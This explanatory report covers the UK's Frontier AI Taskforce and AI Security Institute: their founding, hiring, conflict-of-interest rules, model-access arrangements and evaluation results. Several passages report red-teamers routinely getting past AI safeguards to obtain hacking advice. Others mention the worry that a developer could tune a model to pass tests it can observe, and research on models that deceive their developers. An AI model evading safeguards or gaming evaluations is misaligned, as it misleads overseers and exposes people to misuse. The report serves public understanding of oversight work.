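# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce as a "startup inside government", and the lessons drawn from it

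## What was the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in what sense was it a startup?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small unit of the British government that in 2023 brought AI researchers into the civil service to test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it. It mainly ran evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Ministers announced the unit in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, renamed it in September, and in November turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Prime Minister Andy Burnham launched a separate body, the AI Taskforce, in July 2026. Ministers cited the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce as a model for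 both, in the new body's case in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

"The Taskforce is a start-up inside government," Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and the AI Security Institute's website still describes the institute as designed "like a startup in the government". The Taskforce was part of a ministry and had no investors and nothing to sell, so it was not literally a startup. The term is more accurate as a description of its pace and manner, and the official papers show fairly exactly where the likeness ended.

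### From a growth plan to a safety team

The taskforce first appeared in the Integrated Review Refresh, a March 2023 update of Britain's foreign and security policy. On 24 April Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary Michelle Donelan committed an initial £100 million to it. The plan included safety but focused mainly on growth and public services. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the unit would invest in public service procurement and in infrastructure for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It aimed to build "sovereign" national capability, and the first pilots in public services were due within six months. TNW's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) took this to mean that the taskforce would develop foundation models itself.

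A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In that day's joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the three agreed only to "work closely" with the Taskforce. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), drawing partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from polite talk about economic opportunity to the risks, and got each of them to agree to let British officials test new models before release. Sunak publicly described a similar commitment on 12 June, saying in the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the companies had committed to "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. The two sides still had to negotiate what that phrase meant in practice.

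In the same speech, Sunak presented the £100 million as money for AI safety and said no other government was spending as much on it. Seven weeks earlier, the same sum had been intended for infrastructure and procurement.

Hogarth's appointment followed on 18 June. In July Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a proposal for what the new chair should do, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023). He wanted the unit to prompt companies' models remotely, run openly available models on its own machines, and judge for itself whether either kind lent itself to serious misuse. He also imagined a system in which the government let companies release a model only after state experts had examined it. It is hard to tell whether the proposal influenced ministers, but the unit's testing ended up close to what he described.

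On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name explicitly acknowledged the unit's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Formally, the unit kept all three of its original jobs. The press release, as BusinessCloud carried it, put safety research first and promised that the unit would build up "the other two parts of its mission", finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capabilities, in the coming months. The Taskforce never did so. When it became AISI on 2 November, both jobs stayed in DSIT as policy functions, under the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

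The taskforce's narrow mission developed in steps over roughly six months, but people soon described it as if it had been there from the start. By 3 November, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) described a "government start-up created in April" with the aim of evaluating frontier models, which is not what the April announcement promised.

Money was probably one reason the Taskforce focused on safety research rather than building a sovereign model. Hogarth told TIME (*Ian Hogarth*, 2023) that Britain could not compete with the technology giants in training frontier models, because companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, while safety research was "much less capital-intensive". The Taskforce's budget would have covered about one attempt at a sovereign model, but it could pay for a serious team of testers.

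### The people

Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had invested in more than 50 AI companies. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning that the corporate race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy humanity. He chaired the taskforce unpaid. He told TIME that it would start with nearer dangers, mainly cyberattacks and the design of pathogens.

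Ollie Ilott, the director, led the civil servants. He came from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office, and had earlier headed the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth credited him with "General Groves" energy, after the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, and admitted in the same report that he was still learning to speak "civil service" himself. As an outsider with contacts in the AI industry, Hogarth would have been of limited use in a ministry without someone beside him who knew how to get a decision through it.

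Nitarshan Rajkumar, the first researcher, had interrupted a doctorate to advise Donelan and was the only frontier AI researcher in the department when Hogarth arrived in June. He and Hogarth did the first round of hiring in July. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chair of the government's research agency ARIA, helped design the unit in the spring, as TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) recounts, and advised ministers on it while they looked for a chair. From August he was also Sunak's representative for the international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November. Henry de Zoete, another entrepreneur, was Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street and is now AISI's director.

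Several people share credit for the founding. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* credits de Zoete with leading the national AI strategy, "including the establishment" of the institute, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* describes Rajkumar as its co-founder. Both claims can be true, and they suggest that treating Hogarth as the sole founder leaves out people who were at work before he arrived.

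The advisory board initially had seven members, including Clifford as vice-chair. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before co-founding the Alignment Research Center. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a practising doctor who had chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Unlike most start-up boards, this one included the head of an intelligence agency, and its security members gave the unit access to knowledge about weapons and cyber threats that no private tester had.

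### The Vaccine Taskforce as template

In both its April and June announcements, the government named the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, as the model. Admirers of the Vaccine Taskforce remember its outside chair, direct access to the prime minister, separate budget and tolerance of risk. The Frontier AI Taskforce had some of these features more fully than others.

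The practice of appointing a chair from outside government did carry over from the Vaccine Taskforce. That taskforce's first head was the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, and in November 2020 the government had to answer questions in Parliament about the appointment process, the head's code of conduct and the budget (UK Parliament, *Private Notice Question*, 2020). In 2023 ministers dealt with some of these concerns in advance. Under the terms published in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth agreed to divest his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. He sold a stake in Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

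Access to the prime minister also carried over, since Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary. Formal responsibility for the spending ran instead through a Senior Responsible Officer in DSIT, who oversaw the civil servants working beside the researchers and reported to the Permanent Secretary, the department's top civil servant.

The Frontier AI Taskforce's £100 million budget was very large for AI safety in 2023 but very small compared with that of its model, the Vaccine Taskforce, which had spent £3.3 billion on developing and buying vaccines by the end of October 2021, according to a ministerial answer in Streetguide's *Vaccine Taskforce* (2022). Of the startup features, tolerance of risk has the least documentary support. The Vaccine Taskforce ordered from several developers before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In its 2023 announcements about the AI taskforce,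 the government promised quick decisions but mentioned no comparable freedom to lose money, though a team that tests software has few occasions to take that kind of risk.

The June announcement said the new unit would have the same "delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. In Whitehall the term normally means the amount a department may commit without going back to the Treasury for approval. A minister used it that way in February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Vaccine Taskforce* (2026), when she said that further units on the vaccine model would get "increased delegated authority limits, if necessary". The June announcement gave no figure, and in September a background note to the first progress report said the Taskforce's spending was subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department's. Perhaps ministers had only meant that the chair would be free to set the direction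 of the work. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, by contrast, explicitly gives a later defence unit "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls".

The Vaccine Taskforce, the precedent for the Frontier AI Taskforce, also had less freedom than its reputation suggests. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the Treasury listed among its pandemic aims helping Accounting Officers to keep spending regular and proper "at all times". An Accounting Officer is the official, normally the head of a department, who must answer personally to Parliament for how that department uses public money. For the Frontier AI Taskforce, this was DSIT's Permanent Secretary, a career civil servant. If the Taskforce had wasted its £100 million, the Permanent Secretary would have had to answer Parliament's questions about the accounts, while ministers answered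 those about the policy.

The Taskforce most resembled a start-up in its progress reports. Hogarth wrote in the first person, counted time in weeks, announced new recruits and partners by name, and ended with an appeal for applicants. The third report, by then from the AI Safety Institute, has a section headed "Talent density is key", and a fourth had followed by May 2024. Founders write to their investors in much this way, and like them, Hogarth was judging his own work. The government's website files his first report under "Independent report", but he chaired the Taskforce and chose the measure of its growth, the combined years of frontier experience on the team. The reports are therefore good evidence of dates, names and intentions, but weaker evidence of success.

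| Like a start-up | Ordinary government |
|---|---|
| Speed: a board, a research director and the first partners within 11 weeks | The same Treasury spending controls as the rest of DSIT |
| A founder-like chair from outside the civil service | The Permanent Secretary as Accounting Officer |
| Public updates in the style of letters to investors | Ministers answerable to Parliament, and spending reported in DSIT's annual accounts |
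| One narrow mission, in practice from summer 2023 and formally from November | DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and the standard rules on jobs that people take after leaving government |

### Why a government should test AI models at all

The case for the unit depended on the apparent constraints on the right of the table. Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, because "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". In 2023 most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. A tester that answered to Parliament and whose chair had sold his shares had a better claim to neutrality than the developers.

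This argument supports independent testing, but it does not show that the tester must be a state. The non-profit ARC Evals had already examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the Taskforce itself took it on as a partner. A state is needed for some tests, such as whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because they require knowledge that governments restrict. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, added that such tests could have legal consequences for private actors. She also argued that governments could not write sensible rules for a technology they did not understand.

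Clifford gave MPs another reason a week after the Bletchley summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he thought responsible. It could take that long because it had no serious competitor at the time. With rivals in the market, every month of testing would be a month without customers, and he expected very strong pressure to release early.

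That is a sound explanation of why companies might test too little, but a government tester may not solve the problem, because outside testing slows a release only if the company agrees to wait. AISI's founding paper disclaimed any responsibility for release decisions. The Taskforce also depended on the developers for access to their models. Two months after Sunak's speech, TIME asked Hogarth what access the government had secured, and he declined to give details.

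## How did it hire AI researchers into government, and what got in the way?

Access to models would have been little use to the Taskforce without people who could test them. In June 2023 the only such person among DSIT's about 1,500 civil servants was Rajkumar, who had three years' experience of frontier AI. A month earlier Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right. Hogarth quoted the remark in the Taskforce's first report and replied that it "cannot be true" if society was to cope with the pace of AI.

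Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of frontier AI experience. He updated the figure three times, then switched to counting researchers. The rates below are the published figures divided by the weeks between them.

| Date | Combined years of experience | Years added per week | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | over 50 | about 4 | not given |
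| 30 October 2023 | 150 | about 13 | not given |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | between 1 and 2 | 23 |
| May 2024 | not given | – | over 30 |

The team's combined years of experience rose about seventeenfold in the first 11 weeks, but the team had started with only one person. The total grew most in the run-up to the Bletchley summit, by 100 years in under eight weeks, and then rose 12% over the following three months. In September Hogarth had planned to enlarge the team by "another order of magnitude", which would have meant about 500 years on his own measure, but the last figure he published was a third of that.

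In February 2024, Hogarth also set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The team had passed 30 by May, according to the *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024), so it was gaining about two people a month and needed nearly three to reach even the lower end of the target. It is unclear whether it got there on time, because *Our First Year*, the institute's anniversary post of November 2024 (Ilott and Leung), gave no headcount. The AI Security Institute now lists more than 100 technical staff, so it has since passed the target.

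Like AISI, the government's separate Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for public services, hired slowly. It started with 30 employees in November 2023 and had just over 40 in September 2024, a little over 60% of its intended size (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*).

### What "years of experience" left out

The years-of-experience figure has one advantage over a headcount as a measure of state capacity, which is that a minister cannot inflate it by moving generalists into the team. In February 2024 DSIT's AI policy directorate and AISI had roughly 200 officials between them, according to Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, but AISI had only 23 technical researchers. Counting all 200 as AI capacity would have been much more misleading than anything Hogarth did.

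But the figure is a poor measure of how much work the team could do. Hogarth never defined "frontier AI experience" in his reports, or explained whether he counted part-time staff in full. If he did, a professor with ten years in the field working one day a week would have added as much to the figure as ten full-time engineers with a year each. The engineers would build more of the tests, though the professor might be more useful for choosing which risks to test.

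The number of people included in the total is also hard to establish. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament, undated but apparently from autumn 2023, gives the Taskforce 14 researchers. They would average under four years each using the September total and nearly 11 using the October total, which would mean very different teams. By early 2024 the average was about seven years.

Some of the growth may not have come from hiring. A team of about 20 people gains five years of combined experience every three months by staying in post. If Hogarth updated the figure for existing staff, that would account for more than a quarter of the 18 years added after the summit.

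The measure also does not capture retention. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, appeared prominently in the first report and had gone by the third. Hogarth had engaged him to help plan research before the summit, and he returned to academia and advocacy after six months, so his departure was not a failure to keep him. Rumman Chowdhury's departure looks less planned. She had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, and Hogarth announced her in October as a leader of the work on AI's effects on society. By February, Hogarth wrote, the two sides had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. Both departures presumably lowered the total, so the team must have recruited somewhat more people than the net figure shows.

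Hogarth attributed the quieter winter for hiring to a decision to consolidate the team around a core research and engineering plan. This is plausible, because the vacancies he listed in February included a head of engineering and team leads for cyber security and safeguards, jobs that depend more on the right skills than on years of experience in frontier AI.

### How the unit attracted people

Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that persuading leading researchers to join was "the hardest challenge". Companies offered more money, more prestige and more chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation," he wrote, "but we can compete on mission." The mission was to build the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. To partly offset the companies' other advantages, he promised researchers the model access and computing power they would have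 had at a leading company. Much of this was not yet in place in 2023. The team worked with Downing Street's data science unit to get computing power while the University of Bristol prepared to build Isambard-AI, the supercomputer for larger experiments.

The case of Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, is probably the best test of whether the mission could attract researchers. He recalled in *Reflections on AISI* in 2026 that he took the job expecting to set aside technical safety research to advise on policy, so he joined for what a government could do, not for his own research. He later called this expectation "a bad take" because he found far more room for independent research than he had expected. Other staff left multimillion-dollar packages and told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Star, that they were doing a government "tour of duty". However,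 all this testimony comes from people who accepted jobs, and Hogarth never published how many researchers turned the Taskforce down.

Irving's arrival also mattered for recruiting others. During the first round of hiring, in July 2023, one candidate told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people but doubted they would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth told this story when he announced Irving's appointment seven months later, and invited readers who wanted to work with Irving to apply. Senior hires carry unusual weight because the field is so small. Donelan told MPs that, by some accounts, everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the advisory board, also thought that good early hires made later hiring easier. The technical team grew by at least seven between February and May, but that count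 is based on announcements, which can come before start dates. Irving, for example, only started in April.

Academics could join without resigning from their universities. Yarin Gal became research director in September 2023 and remained an associate professor at Oxford. Keeping a secure university post removed most of the risk of joining a unit that was 11 weeks old and might have closed after the summit. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined as a research director in early 2024 and still holds the post while running his laboratory at the university. Other organisations could also lend their staff to the government temporarily, on secondment. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, came this way to develop tests of AI's social effects.

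Partner organisations supplied skills that the Taskforce had not yet hired. Trail of Bits, a security firm, assigned its work on AI and cyber attacks to Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex. Apollo Research studied how people might lose control of AI systems, including through models that deceive their developers. Gryphon Scientific was also a partner. The Taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October 2023, according to the summary of its second report, and AISI had more than 20 by February. The team's own experience grew by 12% over the same winter.

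Relying on outside partners was a sensible way to have something to show at Bletchley, but it is a weaker way to build state capacity, because a contractor's knowledge leaves with the contractor unless someone inside has learned from it. Hogarth seems to have seen partners as an addition to the staff rather than a replacement, and he kept hiring. In May 2024 he announced an office in San Francisco, partly to reach researchers who would not move to London.

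### Conflicts of interest

Almost anyone who knew enough about frontier AI to be useful had worked for, invested in or taken money from the companies that the unit would test. Donelan told MPs this in December 2023 and said that people without such ties were "not the type of people you would want" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, said that officials dealt with Hogarth's conflicts of interest by first defining the scope of the Taskforce's work. He then agreed to sell every holding that fell within it, and Munby went through his portfolio with him line by line.

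Hogarth was to sell investments, including his stake in Anthropic, at their value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from anything he learned in the job. The sales were still incomplete in December, six months after the announcement. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the New York Times, in an article that The Star carried.

For other recruits, DSIT set up a team that handled only the Taskforce's conflicts of interest. Munby said this sped up hiring as well as providing a safeguard, because candidates could find out early which shares they would have to sell. Disclosure was the weak point. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked whether the department would publish the leadership's outside interests, and Munby replied that it would follow normal civil service practice. Munby added that running updates on large private holdings could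 move markets. Long Bailey concluded that MPs would have to take the department's word for it, and Munby did not disagree. Hogarth appears to have made a real sacrifice, but Parliament had no documents to verify it.

### The rules on appointments

Hogarth wrote little about what got in his way. In May 2024 he left readers to speculate about the "difficulties and bureaucracy" the unit had overcome. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, named specific obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*: rigid promotion structures, slow and restrictive security clearance, name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels.

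Several of these stem from section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which requires departments to appoint civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". Stuart (2024), the head of the Civil Service Commission, reminded departments of this requirement. The Commission regulates civil service hiring and can allow exceptions, initially for up to two years. The Civil Service Commission (2024) lists ten kinds, including exceptions for temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. The Commission must approve in advance any exception at or above Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, the level normally held by directors.

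That threshold was awkward for AISI because the Commission applies it to salary as well as grade, so a research engineer who manages nobody can reach it on pay alone. In the AI industry, a candidate normally goes from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A department that had to ask permission for each senior hire could easily lose the candidate while it waited.

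AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted Class Approvals. A class approval gives a department permission to make several exceptional appointments under agreed conditions before it has identified the people, so it doesn't have to apply separately for each one. AISI still had to put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews, keep to the agreed types of role and report on whom it appointed. The Commission began with a small number of posts and raised DSIT's allowance once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting. It has since extended the method to other organisations.

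AISI used it for 15 of the appointments reported between April and October 2025 in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). They included a head of alignment, a chief information security officer and several software and research engineers. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments, while every other appointment on the list was a secondment.

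A class approval makes hiring quicker but doesn't provide a way to keep people after their two-year terms, the first of which end from about spring 2027. To keep them, AISI will probably need one of the ten exceptions, which allows departments to make suitable temporary staff permanent. Class approvals also don't explain the burst of hiring in 2023, because AISI only approached the Commission in 2024. It also recruited through ordinary channels, advertising for research scientists, engineers and team leads on the public Civil Service Jobs site in January 2024, as WiredGov recorded.

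There is a good case for open competition because it stops people in power from giving public jobs to their friends. That could happen unintentionally in a small field where founders recruit through their own networks. Name-blind sifting has a similar purpose, but Wallich objects that it can make niche technical talent harder to identify. A researcher's publications are often the best evidence of ability, and an assessor can hardly weigh them without learning who wrote them. Members of a standard panel may also be unable to judge a technical answer.

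The AI Security Institute (AISI) still hires by competition but has changed how it assesses candidates. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills tests such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Even for non-technical posts, AISI does not insist on the formulaic answers (situation, task, action, result) that civil service interviewers often expect.

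### Clearance and pay

Security clearance is harder to work around. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every role needs clearance, but as Wallich points out, an American specialist can join AISI and then be unable to share what they know in a classified meeting. This weakens one of the main arguments for having a state tester, that it can combine expertise in AI with secret knowledge about weapons.

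AISI has narrowed the pay gap, but it remains large. AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary for technical posts, and contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension. Apart from senior leaders, staff could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) in 2026. That is high for a civil servant, but less than a tenth of what a researcher with a multimillion-dollar offer could earn elsewhere. The gap probably hurts retention most. A researcher may accept it for two years but find it much harder to justify for ten, particularly if promotion is slow. AISI's careers page now lists both Irving and Gal as former staff, although Irving said he left for family reasons and called it his favourite job to date.

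### How insiders explain it

In early 2024 Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, suggested to Clifford that he had seen only new public bodies with money and political cover. Clifford agreed: "I'm playing on easy mode!" He said he knew more capable people whom government had left "profoundly disillusioned". He thought AISI drew talent because its purpose was clear and someone had removed the usual obstacles between a person's work and its effect, and he doubted that this would carry over easily to a job like reforming pensions. His admission is more persuasive because he had helped design the Taskforce and had every reason to credit the design. But he was speaking of his own experience, and had spent only about ten weeks working intensively on the summit. The researchers who stayed still had to deal with vetting and pay bands.

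Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA, a think tank, that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. Top talent can't explain the hiring, because it was the result of the hiring. The other three reasons fit the summer of 2023 well, although the Taskforce was not entirely free, since it followed the ordinary rules on spending and conflicts of interest. They fit the following winter less well, because the team's growth fell to about a tenth of its earlier pace even though Sunak was still prime minister, the money was still there and the rules had not tightened.

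The difference was that the summit was over. Its fixed date in November had given officials a reason to hurry and researchers a reason to join at once, and it had suited people like Krueger who could spare only a few months. Bradley's list also omits location. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Irving and others could change employers without moving.

Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government fell during his two years there, because people who turn freedom into results tend to get more of it. The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, describes much the same process and calls it "earned autonomy". But it attributes AISI's greater autonomy to regular reporting and well-run interviews, and does not mention research results. A new unit has neither kind of record, so in 2023 the Taskforce had to rely on the prime minister's backing.

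## What did the Taskforce become, and what has it achieved?

Sunak, whose backing had given the Taskforce its authority, lost office in July 2024, eight months after he turned it into AISI. The institute has since worked under two more prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI would evaluate advanced systems, do safety research and share what it learned, but it would not be a regulator.

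Before the election, Labour promised to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. The government has not done so, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model.

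On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and making child sexual abuse images. It also ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start.

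The founding paper for AISI, now the AI Security Institute, listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the things it would probably test. Ministers have since dropped some of that plan, but the institute still studies how AI might influence people or escape human control, neither of which is security in the ordinary sense. In 2025 it published a study of how chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

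In July 2026 Burnham abolished DSIT, and AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (Markson, 2026, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*). In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that the break-up was a mistake, because such reorganisations are expensive and distracting and the AI minister would now have to work across two departments. Her argument concerns the department as a whole, and AISI itself probably lost less because it moved closer to the prime minister.

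### Staff and money

AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, plus separate policy, operations and strategy teams, but gives no total. In May 2026 the New York Times, in the article that The Star carried, reported "roughly 100 employees". AISI's description is more specific, so the 100 probably covers only researchers and engineers.

AISI receives £66 million per financial year, so the New York Times figure of £360 million must cover several years, about five and a half at the current rate. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power. Burnham's first Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI will get only part of that money, and the document does not give a breakdown.

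### How AISI got access to the models

TIME later reconstructed how officials and the three companies settled what Sunak's "early or priority access" would mean in practice.

Officials began by asking for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, they could have run each model on secure government machines, asked it about classified subjects and studied its inner workings without its developer watching. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting their systems from theft, and giving the weights to one government would have invited requests from others, democratic or not. Officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

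Using an interface meant connecting to computers that the companies controlled. A company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them without fixing the unsafe behaviour, so the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, AISI's testers would not enter classified information. They use substitutes instead because, as Irving explained, a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

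The substitutes are sensible, but they don't provide everything a state tester was supposed to offer. AISI can use secret knowledge to choose the question and judge the answer, but it can't directly check whether a model knows the secret. It also has to take the promise about logs on trust, since it presumably can't inspect the companies' servers.

Under this arrangement, AISI can measure what a model can do, attack its safeguards and report the weaknesses to its developer, including before release if the developer allows enough time. It cannot demand a model, order a fix or delay a launch. As of early 2025, it also could not examine the weights of frontier models because it lacked the access, expertise and equipment. Irving said that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

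It is less clear how much AISI learns about the way companies build their models. AISI says its partnerships give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. Companies may describe some of their methods and withhold the rest.

### What AISI has produced

AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. It tested at least three of them before their public release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it found no significant new risks. But in joint tests with the American institute on a version of Claude, the testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards. It also beat every other model they had tried at software tasks that might speed up AI research.

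The methods vary widely in the time and effort they take. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, AISI gives AI to novices or computer science undergraduates and measures whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task. These studies are slow, but they come closest to measuring whether a model makes a person more dangerous, which is what matters to a government.

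In May 2024 AISI made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, available to anyone, and that November it added dozens of ready-made tests. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, and so do some leading developers. Its value is easier to establish than the value of most of AISI's work, because outsiders chose it when they could have built their own tools.

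In December 2025, AISI published the Frontier AI Trends Report, which brought together tests of over 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as AISI's first public overview, drawn from two years of testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, and safeguards. More recently, AISI compared models whose weights anyone can download with the leading closed ones. On hacking skills, the best recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This gives a government a rough estimate of how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

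AISI's best-known test was of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic held the model back from general release because of its hacking ability, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. That spring, AISI also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours.

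### Did the tests change anything?

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gives the clearest testimony that its work has changed models. In spring 2026 the team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and get hacking advice from it. AISI passes such findings to the developers, who "try to fix it, report something back to us", Davies told the New York Times. The government's factsheet also says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, write that AISI identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release.

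All of these claims come from AISI or its parent department. They are believable, since a company has good reason to fix a flaw it has just been shown, but they provide little evidence of how much safer the models became. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Each repair might still make the next attack slower and more expensive, but a single figure of six hours can't show this. AISI would need to publish how long its team took to break the same model before and after a repair.

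The evidence of an effect on policy is better. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments within days of starting work in 2024. In the commitments, 16 AI companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The influence was on the wording, and the promises were voluntary.

A more substantial case came on 30 November 2026, when AISI published its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors told Burnham that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times reported that Burnham quoted the letter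 to a parliamentary committee that day (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement on AI safety through the G20, with AISI publishing details of new standards for discussion.

AISI was one of several prompts for Burnham. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had just hit the work and pensions ministry. Even so, the prime minister quoted AISI's advice while announcing decisions, which is much stronger evidence of its influence than a general assurance that officials are listening. None of those decisions binds a company yet.

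### Objections to the voluntary model

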